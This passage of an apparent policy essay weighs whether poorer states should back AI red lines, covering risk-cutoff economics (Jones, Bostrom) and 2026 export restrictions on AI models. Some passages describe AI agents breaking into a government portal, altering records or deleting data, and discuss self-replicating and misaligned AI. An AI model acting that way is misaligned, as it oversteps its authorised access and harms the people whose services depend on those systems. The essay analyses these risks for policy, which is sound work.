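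Australia has considerable resources for responding to a break-in. Services Australia's security centre operates day and night, and the Australian Signals Directorate helped with the forensic investigation. Even so, Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw after OpenAI described it. Many African governments have far fewer resources. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Several had teams to respond to computer incidents, but no African country had an AI safety institute. These findings describe policy rather than the security of particular systems, so they are only indirect evidence that a break-in would do more damage in Africa.

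Relying on foreign-run systems also exposes states, though the 2026 incidents did not test this. American and Chinese companies supply much of Africa's digital infrastructure. Segun and colleagues cite Huawei's plans to invest $430 million in data centres on the continent and Alibaba's cloud services in South Africa. If a country's tax office, hospitals and largest bank all ran on one foreign provider's cloud, and an agent managing that cloud began deleting data, all three could stop at once. The engineers able to repair them would be abroad, and larger customers would also be demanding their help.

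A poor state would not necessarily be safer running everything itself. Australia's Medicare portal was the country's own, and an agent still got in. A large cloud provider usually has better security than a ministry with two technicians, so moving to one may make a break-in less likely, but it may also make the rare serious failure much worse.

Safety test results may also not apply in local conditions. A developer who confirms that an agent stops when told to in English may learn little about whether it understands the same instruction in Hausa or Amharic. The developer might also assume that a trained operator is watching. In a rural clinic, one nurse may be responsible for the patients, the computer and the generator, and could take hours to notice that an agent was altering records. Segun and colleagues propose an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and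 an African institute that could do this kind of work.

This mechanism is plausible, but the disclosed incidents are not evidence for or against it. The model that entered the Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards everywhere, so better tests in local languages would not have stopped it. Such tests would matter more for the products that people in these countries use.

### What makes it less exposed

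Many of the poorest states are safer than Australia in one respect, because they rely less on computers connected to the internet. An agent can only break into a connected system, so an agent working from California cannot copy or change records that a health ministry keeps on paper. Staff who still know how to work on paper can also keep a service going after its computers fail.

States without frontier labs also have fewer agents in use. This gives them some protection against failures at home, such as a company's agent paying the wrong suppliers or deleting the company's files, but none against an agent that enters from abroad, as the one in the Medicare case did.

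Both kinds of protection may be short-lived. According to Abungu and colleagues, the share of people in Myanmar who used the internet rose from less than 1% in 2011 to about 44% in 2020. A country that goes online so quickly can acquire modern services before it has people to defend them. It may also rely on a few systems for almost everything. Most adults in Kenya use a single mobile-money service, M-Pesa, so an M-Pesa failure would affect a larger share of the population than a failure at any one Australian bank.

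A state can have fewer incidents and still lose a larger share of its income. Suppose a rich state with an annual income of 1,000 units has ten incidents in a year and loses 1 unit in each. A poor state with an income of 100 units has only two, but it recovers slowly and loses 3 units in each. The poor state loses 6% of its income, compared with 1% for the rich state. With different numbers the rich state could lose the larger share, and nobody has collected the data needed to tell which numbers are more realistic.

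### The argument from existing vulnerabilities

Abungu and colleagues, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, argue more broadly that "highly capable AI" will harm poorer countries more. The term refers to systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years of 2024. They expect the effects to spread everywhere, as those of mobile phones and social media did. Many countries in the Global South already have weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict and economies that depend on cheap labour, and they argue that highly capable AI will make each of these problems worse.

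Their most detailed argument is economic. Poorer countries have often grown by selling cheap labour to richer ones. AI could let companies bring call-centre work home, and robots may then let them do the same with manufacturing, which would take away poorer countries' main advantage in trade.

This is a serious risk, but it does not require anyone to lose control of an AI system. The same is true of most of the other ways in which Abungu and colleagues expect harm to arise:

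| Channel | Existing vulnerability | Does it require loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | Dependence on cheap labour and exports | No: automation can do this while working as intended |
| Armed conflict | Recurring wars | No, though an autonomous weapon could also malfunction |
| Authoritarianism | Weak state institutions | No: a government directs the surveillance |
| Manipulation | High trust in technology | No, though a misaligned system could also manipulate people |
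| Cultural subordination | Cultures with less global influence | No |
| Loss of control | None specific to the Global South | Yes |

The economic channel is the least clear-cut because it overlaps with the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Anyone who counts gradual disempowerment as loss of control would have to count part of the economic harm too. Under the definition used here, a call centre that closes because an obedient AI is cheaper is an example of economic harm rather than loss of control.

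The loss-of-control channel differs from the other five. Abungu and colleagues warn that misaligned models could cause great loss of life or even human extinction, but this reasoning applies equally to Malawi and Canada. It shows that people in the Global South are exposed, but not that they are more exposed than people elsewhere. Their exposure is still worth pointing out to governments that regard the subject as somebody else's concern. The introduction's list of context-specific risks to the Global South includes the other five channels but omits this one.

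The paper's material does support a more modest argument, that a limited failure of control would do more harm in some countries than in others. A weak state would take longer to notice that an AI system had gone wrong and to stop it. People with high trust in technology might keep following the system's advice in the meantime. In a country at war, a malfunctioning autonomous weapon would be more likely to be near civilians. But weak institutions also increase the harm from epidemics, droughts and financial crises, so the argument establishes a general vulnerability to shocks, including those from AI.

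Segun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Africa, where they consider the risks potentially more severe despite lower use of AI. Their support is not fully independent, because they cite the CIGI paper for the claim and Abungu co-wrote both papers. Their African examples also mostly concern people misusing AI, rather than AI systems failing to do what their users wanted. In Zimbabwe and Uganda, activists fear that governments will use facial recognition against opponents. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech inflamed ethnic conflict.

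The difference affects what these states should ask for. A ban on self-replicating AI would not help a worker whose call centre had closed or an activist under surveillance in Bulawayo. A government that accepted everything in the CIGI paper could reasonably put trade, policing and arms control ahead of red lines on loss of control. It might also conclude from the Australian case that its first demand should be to be told within days when a foreign company's AI agent has entered its systems.

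## Could a poorer state rationally accept more risk than a rich one?

Two states can face the same probability of catastrophe and still disagree about whether the benefits of AI are worth the risk. A decision-maker's risk cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still choose those benefits. Economic models suggest that, if the benefits reach them, poorer people should have a higher cutoff than richer people, because extra income does more for them.

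Latecomer governments do not decide whether anyone builds superintelligence, but the highest risk they would accept affects which agreements they should want. A government that considers the gamble worthwhile has a reason to oppose a rule that would prevent it.

### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by a rate g each year but has a probability δ each year of killing everyone. Society can run it for as many years as it likes. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to

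c = c₀ × e^(gT)

and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Society should choose T to make expected wellbeing as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × u(c)

Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consuming c, and death counts as zero. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk happen at once and that survivors enjoy the result forever. Population size and the discount rate then affect gains and losses equally, so they cancel out.

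Running the AI for one more year costs δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything that makes life worth living. It brings a benefit of g × c × u′(c), where g × c is the extra consumption and u′(c) is the wellbeing that one more unit provides. Dividing both by c × u′(c) gives the condition for continuing:

δ ≤ g / v(c), where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, based on estimates that the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth about $10 million. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6. If AI raised consumption by 10% a year, Americans should accept an annual extinction risk of up to 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%.

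How long they should continue depends on how quickly v(c) rises as they get richer. Economists describe this with a number called γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value:

- With γ = 1, known as log utility, v(c) = ū + log c. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are.
- With γ above 1, v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1). Extra consumption soon adds very little, and wellbeing can never exceed the ceiling ū.

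Jones sets the constant ū so that v(c) equals 6 at current US consumption. In both cases, people value a year of life at more years of consumption as they get richer, which is why AI safety has been described as a luxury good.

If the annual risk is 1%, society should stop when v(c) reaches 10. With log utility, this takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches about one in three. With γ = 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, Americans should not start at all.

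Jones also considers a one-off gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth is much faster, but there is a single, immediate chance that everyone dies. The risk cutoff is the probability at which the two options are equally good:

δ* = 1 − (expected wellbeing without AI) / (expected wellbeing if AI succeeds)

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
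|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because wellbeing has an upper limit. Longer life justifies a much larger one. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, plus another 1% for the chance of dying. Halving mortality lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. A one-in-four chance of losing that future cancels the gain, which is why the cutoffs with lower mortality start at about 25%.

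Jones stresses that the annual risks of 1% and 2% are made up. He also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it, and treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and counting it that way would lower the cutoffs. People in a small nation might feel the same about its disappearance, since its language and institutions would be lost too.

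### Applying the model to a poorer country

Jones says that people in the poorest countries, and low-income people in the United States, would be more willing to gamble their lives for much higher living standards, but he does not calculate how much more. The figures below are a new calculation that applies his rule with log utility and assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year.

| Consumption per person | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Highest acceptable annual risk | Share of the growth needed to accept as much risk as the US |
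|---|---|---|---|
| US level ($40,000) | 6.0 | 1.7% | 100% |
| Half ($20,000) | 5.3 | 1.9% | 88% |
| A tenth ($4,000) | 3.7 | 2.7% | 62% |
| A fiftieth ($800) | 2.1 | 4.8% | 35% |

At a tenth of US consumption, log c is −2.3, so v(c) falls from 6 to 3.7 and the acceptable risk rises from 1.7% (10% ÷ 6) to 2.7% (10% ÷ 3.7). If the actual risk were 2% a year, the United States should want the AI switched off and the poorer state should want it kept on.

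This result depends on both countries getting the full 10%. If the poorer state gets only 6.2%, its cutoff falls to 1.7%, the same as the American one. If it gets less than about 62% of the added growth, it should be more cautious than the United States. A state that expected to gain nothing, perhaps because AI would take its export jobs, should accept no risk.

If the estimate for low-income economies in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also held for much more powerful AI, those economies would get less than half as much growth from it as advanced economies. A state at a tenth of US consumption should then be more cautious than the United States, but a state at a fiftieth could still rationally accept more risk if it got more than 35% of advanced economies' growth. Latecomers' access to advanced AI therefore matters as much as their poverty.

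A poor state may also have other ways to grow. With log utility, the cutoff for Jones's one-off gamble simplifies to

δ* = (g₁ − g₀) / (g₁ + r × v(c))

where g₀ is growth without AI, g₁ is growth with it, and r is the combined rate of discounting and mortality, 2% in Jones's example. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, the United States should accept a risk of up to 36%, and a state with a tenth of its consumption up to 46%. But suppose the poorer state is already growing by 6% a year by adopting existing technology, and AI would raise this to 10%. Its cutoff falls to 23%, well below the American one. Poverty makes the gamble more attractive, but a good chance of escaping poverty without it has the opposite effect.

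All these figures use log utility, which Jones himself finds unappealing in one respect. It implies that any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Economists often prefer values of γ above 1, but with these the model breaks down for poor countries. With γ = 2, matching the US value of 6 gives

v(c) = 7c − 1

where c is consumption as a fraction of the US level. At a tenth of that level, v(c) is −0.3. Taken literally, this means that people living on $4,000 a year would be better off dead and should accept any gamble, however dangerous. The value turns negative below about $5,700 a year, or about $11,000 if γ is 3.

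People on such incomes do value their lives, so the model is wrong about them. Jones notes another lower limit, which he credits to the economist Sherwin Rosen. A year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption, because people must be alive to consume anything. With γ = 2, the model values a year of life below this limit for anyone consuming less than about $11,400 a year.

Measuring v(c) in each country would be better, since the first rule needs only its current value. If people in a poor country valued a year of life at six times their own consumption, they should accept the same risk as Americans for the same growth; at four times, their cutoff would be 2.5%. Whether a poorer state should accept more risk is therefore partly an empirical question that cannot be answered with American data.

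National averages also hide differences within countries. A minister in a poor country may live about as well as the average American and have a similar cutoff for acceptable risk. If so, the government could be more cautious than its poorest citizens would want, or less cautious if officials expected to receive most of the gains.

### Bostrom's case for earlier superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by counting years of life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a well-aligned superintelligence might cure. It might also stop ageing.

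In the simplest version of the argument, people alive today can expect to live for another 40 years on average. With superintelligence, everyone would keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so could expect to live for about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

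Bostrom does not present 97% as an acceptable risk. His later models allow for delay while researchers make AI safer, and for most people's unwillingness to accept an even chance of doubling their remaining years or dying. In these models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. A state that accepted this reasoning could support a red line that allowed time for testing, but it would have to worry about the line becoming permanent. Bostrom warns that an international ban might become permanent or push development into the least cooperative states. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

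Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier AI launch. The old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer one, while the poor have less to lose and more to gain. This gives anyone who thinks society should give extra weight to the worst-off a further reason to prefer an earlier launch.

Poor countries have younger populations, and young people can wait longer, but Bostrom says this doesn't reverse the argument because people in poor countries also have shorter lives. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is much smaller for the average number of years that people now alive have left, but that number is still higher in rich countries.

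Bostrom's formula for the best delay shows how much this remaining gap matters:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk if AI is launched today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% each year. A population with an average of 45 years left to live should wait about 10.3 years, and one with 35 years left should wait about 8.3. A ten-year gap in remaining life expectancy therefore changes the best launch date by only two years.

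Poverty could make a larger difference, because people whose lives are hard have more to gain from a better world. But once life after superintelligence is attractive enough, improving it further hardly changes the best date to build it, because the main concern is surviving to enjoy it. Some of the gap in life expectancy comes from diseases that doctors can already treat. A country could close that part by building clinics and buying medicines, without taking on the risks of superintelligence.

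### Future generations, consent and delivery

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for considering only people alive today. He argues that people also care about future generations, which a calculation of their own life expectancy misses. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader adjusted Bostrom's model to test how much this matters. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay for people who care only about themselves is eight months. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect future generations, the best delay is 11 years, and they could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

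In the same discussion, another reader doubted that most people care that much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which participants, asked directly, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral perspective among several and would not argue that it was the correct one.

In these models, caring about future generations can justify either more caution or more risk, depending largely on whether AI would extend life. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, Jones finds that giving the future more weight lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not affect mortality. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, a figure few governments would act on, because every later generation would also live longer.

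Häggström's other main objection is about consent. He suspects that most people would not accept even a small chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life, and he thinks it would be paternalistic to tell them they have misunderstood their own interests. He proposes that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

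About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, so a majority would have to include many people in latecomer states. Under this principle, a lab in California could not justify the risk by pointing to what poor people in Malawi stood to gain, unless people in Malawi agreed. But if they understood the danger and still wanted the benefits, rich countries that banned the technology would also be overriding their wishes.

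Another objection, raised by a reader in the discussion, is that the calculation includes a longer life for everyone, although national exclusion, high prices or slow distribution could keep treatments from most people. If only about 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy worldwide would rise by a few hours.

The simple model can take this into account. Let a be the chance that a person in a latecomer state actually receives the treatments if superintelligence succeeds. That person's life expectancy increases only if

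x < 1 − 40 / (40 + 1,360 × a)

| Chance of receiving the treatments | Risk cutoff if they extend remaining life to 1,400 years | Risk cutoff if they extend it to 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 33% |
| 10% | 77% | 5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |

The last column replaces 1,360 with 20, the years gained in Bostrom's more modest case. The table shows that the objection is weak if the treatments give recipients more than a thousand extra years, because even a 10% chance of that is extremely valuable. The objection is much stronger if AI brings ordinary medical progress, because a person with a 10% chance of an extra 20 years should accept a risk of no more than 5%.

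Both columns assume that people who miss out carry on living as before. Some readers feared a worse outcome, in which a few powerful people control the AI and use it to dominate everyone else. In that case, a frontier power's success could be a disaster for a latecomer, even though the AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Bostrom doesn't analyze how the benefits would be divided between countries, so his argument about the poor applies to countries only if they share in them.

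### When the danger is years away

Governments usually give less weight to gains and losses further in the future. The discount rate is the percentage by which this weight falls each year. A poor country's government may use a high rate because borrowing is expensive, because its people have urgent needs, or because its leaders doubt they will stay in office.

| Time until the loss | Weight at 3% a year | Weight at 10% a year |
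|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 86% | 62% |
| 20 years | 55% | 15% |
| 50 years | 23% | 0.9% |

A government that discounts the future at 10% a year could reasonably worry about a catastrophe expected in 2031 and almost ignore one expected in 2076, so much depends on when the danger is likely to arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates of the risk under rapid AI progress reach 10% by 2100. Assuming the risk in each period between the survey's dates falls at the period's midpoint, discounting at 10% a year reduces that total to about 2%, while discounting at 3% reduces it to about 5%. Almost all of the risk that remains at the 10% rate falls before 2050.

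A high discount rate can make a government less willing to gamble, because it also shrinks the value of future benefits. In Jones's one-off gamble, people face the danger immediately but wait years for most of the growth. Under the log-utility formula above, raising the discount rate from 1% to 10% lowers the American cutoff from 36% to about 11%. For a state with a tenth of US consumption, the cutoff falls from 46% to about 16%.

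Bostrom also finds that discounting favours a later launch when the main benefit is a longer life. It favours an earlier one only if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. This could be true for very poor people, whom a delay would keep in poverty for longer. Impatience is therefore a good reason to accept the risk when the gains come soon and the danger comes late. A government might reason this way if AI could improve its harvests next year but was unlikely to escape human control for decades.

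### Competing catastrophes

A poor state also has to protect its people from other disasters, such as epidemics and droughts. Even if preventing an AI catastrophe would be worth the cost if it were the only threat, it may not be once the state has dealt with the others. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting catastrophes* that a society should not necessarily prevent every catastrophe, even when the benefit of preventing each one exceeds the cost.

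A poorer state might rationally accept more risk because it can't afford every precaution. Suppose it has an income of 100 units and needs 80 for food and other essentials. It could prevent a famine, an epidemic or an AI disaster for 8 units each. Preventing two of these would leave it with 84 units, but preventing all three would leave 76, which is less than it needs. A richer state with an income of 1,000 could easily pay for all three. The poorer state might choose not to pay to prevent the AI disaster without thinking it unlikely or unimportant, especially if it expected other countries to prevent it.

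Other dangers can also strengthen the case for prevention, so they are not automatically a reason for a country to care less about AI. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, estimate that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption. They also find that the risk of pandemics makes people willing to pay significantly more to reduce the risk of an economic collapse. If an epidemic had already weakened a country's hospitals and drained its budget, the country would find it harder to survive a failure of its payment system.

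A red line also differs from a vaccination programme because most of what a state gives up for it need not come out of the budget. Signing a ban on self-replicating AI takes nothing from a malaria clinic unless the state has to pay for enforcement or the ban delays tools the clinic would have used. Signing does take up officials' time, which can be scarce in a small foreign ministry. Bostrom points out that superintelligence might also help to prevent other catastrophes. Delaying it could therefore leave a country exposed to them for longer.

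Even with a higher risk cutoff, a poorer state could have good reason to give up a lot to make AI safer. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an American, which is more than a year's income per person. Under log utility, the same reduction would be worth about $5,900, or almost 18 months of consumption, to someone who consumes $4,000 a year.

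These sums are worth paying only if they reduce the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the danger and how much spending could reduce it. The best level of spending averaged about 8% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was small or money could do little about it. Spending nothing could also be the best choice for a latecomer facing a large danger, if the frontier powers were the only ones able to reduce it.

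## Would red lines cost latecomer states access to useful AI?

A latecomer that can do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI may still want a red line if it would give up almost nothing by accepting one. It might lose AI products its people already use, and it might give up the option of building frontier systems itself one day. If the red line slowed the United States and China, the latecomer might also wait longer for better products from them.

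### Products, future labs and delay

Latecomer states would probably lose few of the AI products they use now. Fast Company (2025) describes the prohibitions in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* as narrow and aimed at the most severe risks. A ban on AI that copies itself without permission would not take away a translation app in Nairobi or a program that reads X-rays in Dhaka, because neither needs to copy itself.

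Latecomer states would lose more access if developers had to prove before release that a model could never cross a red line. Developers probably cannot prove this yet, so the requirement might keep ordinary products off the market along with dangerous ones. A rule that blocked only models that showed a dangerous ability in tests would leave far more available.

The option of building a frontier system later is much harder to value. In principle, its value is the chance of success multiplied by the value of success. If a frontier lab would be worth 500 units to a country, a 10% chance of building one is worth 50 units and a 0.1% chance is worth half a unit. Japan's chance might be nearer 10% and Malawi's nearer 0.1%, but nobody knows either. The option can be valuable even to a state that never uses it, since a foreign supplier may offer better terms to a customer that could build its own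 model.

A red line would remove only part of this option, because the state could still build anything the line doesn't prohibit. It might even help latecomers catch up. If no country may build self-replicating AI, the leaders have to stop at that limit while other countries keep advancing toward it. A limit on buying chips makes catching up harder, because the leaders already own most of the chips.

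How much a country loses from slower AI progress depends on what limits its use of AI. A clinic without reliable electricity or internet cannot use today's best model, so it may lose nothing if the next one arrives two years late. A country ready to use each new model on release would go without the improvement for two years. If that improvement was worth 1% of national income a year, the country would lose about 2% of one year's income. A state that expected only a small share of the gains would lose less from a delay, so it should accept less risk to avoid one.

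### When safety rules become barriers to entry

Latecomer states could lose much more access to useful AI if governments enforced red lines by restricting chips and computing power. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American rules of this kind hold poorer countries back. They write about the use of AI as a weapon, but some proposals on loss of control rely on similar thresholds for computing power.

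American officials wanted to stop people from using AI to carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons. They never settled which abilities made a model dangerous, and such abilities are hard to measure. Computing power is much easier to measure, so President Biden's executive order on AI covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a framework covering exports of AI chips and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. It gave trusted allies easy access, refused countries of concern, and set quotas for the rest. A country's access therefore depended mainly on its alliances, whether or not anyone there was likely to misuse AI. Developers who could not get enough chips would have to rent AI services from companies in richer countries. Gupta and Reddie, citing an earlier work, describe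 the result for the Global South as "enforced technological underdevelopment".

Compliance costs can also favour large companies. If secure facilities and staff to deal with inspectors cost $20 million, they would take up 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million one.

Gupta and Reddie also warn that a safety rule can turn into a commercial bargain. The Commerce Department announced within four months that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025, the United States approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. A government that had faced a quota on safety grounds could reasonably question how much the quota was about safety.

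This is a strong argument against chip quotas but a weaker one against a duty to register very large training runs. At $2 an hour for a fast chip running at about 40% of its top speed, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would cost roughly $140 million. Few developers in latecomer states could afford that, so the duty would affect hardly any of them at first. It might affect more of them later. As developers learn to build capable models with less computing power, the threshold has to fall to keep covering the dangerous ones, and it would then apply to smaller companies.

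Gupta and Reddie do not estimate how much any country lost under the American rules, and the United States abandoned the framework before most of its requirements took effect. Some of their examples suggest that the loss would be limited. DeepSeek trained a leading model on chips that complied with American export controls. Ukraine's army uses modest hardware to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. Gupta and Reddie use these cases to show that limits on computing power leave many dangerous systems unrestricted. Many useful systems, such as a small model that monitors crops, would also be unrestricted.

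### Economic development without uncontrollable AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks countries can have the benefits of AI without the danger. At the press briefing for the launch of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, he said companies could comply with red lines "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", according to The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Other kinds of AI could support economic development in the meantime. Russell called it "nonsense" that anyone who wants AI for medical diagnosis has to accept AGI that could destroy the world.

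Trials in Africa give this reply some support. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested six weeks of after-school English lessons in Nigeria with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The lessons raised English scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 59% of those who did not take part.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared almost 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Independent doctors judged that clinicians who had a tool based on GPT-4o made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no clear difference in whether patients felt better afterwards. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in the research.

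In a third trial, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). On average, it made no difference to their results. Owners whose businesses were already doing well did about 15% better, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

All the measured gains came from models released in 2023 and 2024, which are now far behind the frontier. A red line that stopped more capable models today would not undo those gains. But GPT-4 was the most capable public model when OpenAI released it. A halt in 2020 would have prevented all three trials, and a halt now could prevent benefits nobody has measured yet. The trials also provide little evidence about national growth, or about how much better a 2026 model would do in the same classroom or clinic.

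Russell's reply is therefore most convincing for products people already use. It is less convincing to someone who shares Bostrom's hope that superintelligence will cure most diseases, because today's chatbots are no substitute for that. Russell also assumes that governments can separate useful AI from dangerous AI. The same general-purpose model can help a nurse with a diagnosis and a hacker with an attack, and in June 2026 people lost access to useful AI because the US government was worried about hacking.

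### How governments restricted access in 2026

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm says it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

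Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributes the order to a reported way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic objected that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. A hospital abroad therefore could not have predicted which model it might lose next.

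American organisations got access back first. On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of those that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on rules for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

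OpenAI faced a milder restriction that month, when the Trump administration asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the process kept its best tools from people who needed them, including "global partners". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July.

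On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft exempts already-public technology and access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft does apply when a company deploys a restricted model on servers abroad. The strictest rules would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

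| Restriction | Who lost access | For how long | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone at first; American organisations regained Mythos 5 early | 19 days for Fable 5 | Anthropic's other models |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Everyone outside a small group of partners | About 13 days | Earlier OpenAI models |
| China's draft controls | Nobody using the models online | Draft open for comment until 15 November | Online services and models already public |

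The direct losses were small. Users in other countries went without the newest American models for less than three weeks, and they could use slightly older ones in the meantime. But some had to stop work without warning. A British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). A customer with employees in Canada went to court to overturn the order.

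The political effects were larger. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* called the suspension the arrival of a "kill switch" that Europeans had long feared. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* asked whether companies would still trust a supplier whose best models could become unavailable overnight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, took a calmer view, treating the episode as a security problem that needed better governance. Most of the reaction came from Europe and India, where politicians and companies were already pressing for domestic AI. That reaction is poor evidence of how the suspension affected Malawi, where fewer people would have been using the models.

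China's draft has had less effect on users so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration process by 22 October, according to an account affiliated with Chinese state television. But the draft matters to a state that wants independence from foreign suppliers. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), Beijing would leave people free to use Chinese models online, where the supplier can cut them off, but would seek more control over transferring models to servers abroad. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials had earlier discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

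### Would an agreement make access more secure?

A red line should be compared with this insecure access, since a latecomer has no guarantee of getting the newest models anyway. Suppose AI is worth 100 units a year to a state, but sudden restrictions reduce that by an average of 10%, to 90. Now suppose an agreement removes some products, which lowers AI's value to 95 units, but also reduces the average loss from sudden restrictions to 2%. The state then gets about 93 units and is better off, even before counting any reduction in risk. If the agreement does nothing about sudden restrictions, the state gets 85.5 units and is worse off.

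An agreement could help by defining in advance what makes a model too dangerous to release. A government that restricted a model would have to publish its reasons and treat foreign and domestic users alike. It might also have to give notice, for example 30 days, so that a hospital in Accra had time to move to another model. The agreement would need an exception for emergencies, because nobody should wait 30 days to shut down a model that is escaping control.

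A list of prohibitions alone would not secure latecomers' access to AI. The June order could have gone ahead unchanged under a treaty that banned only self-replicating AI. An agreement might even make such orders easier to defend, because a government could present a commercial restriction as enforcement of the red line. Trade agreements commonly allow exceptions for national security, and the United States would probably insist on one here. Latecomers would therefore have to negotiate for secure access as a separate term, alongside any funds or technology they wanted in return for joining.

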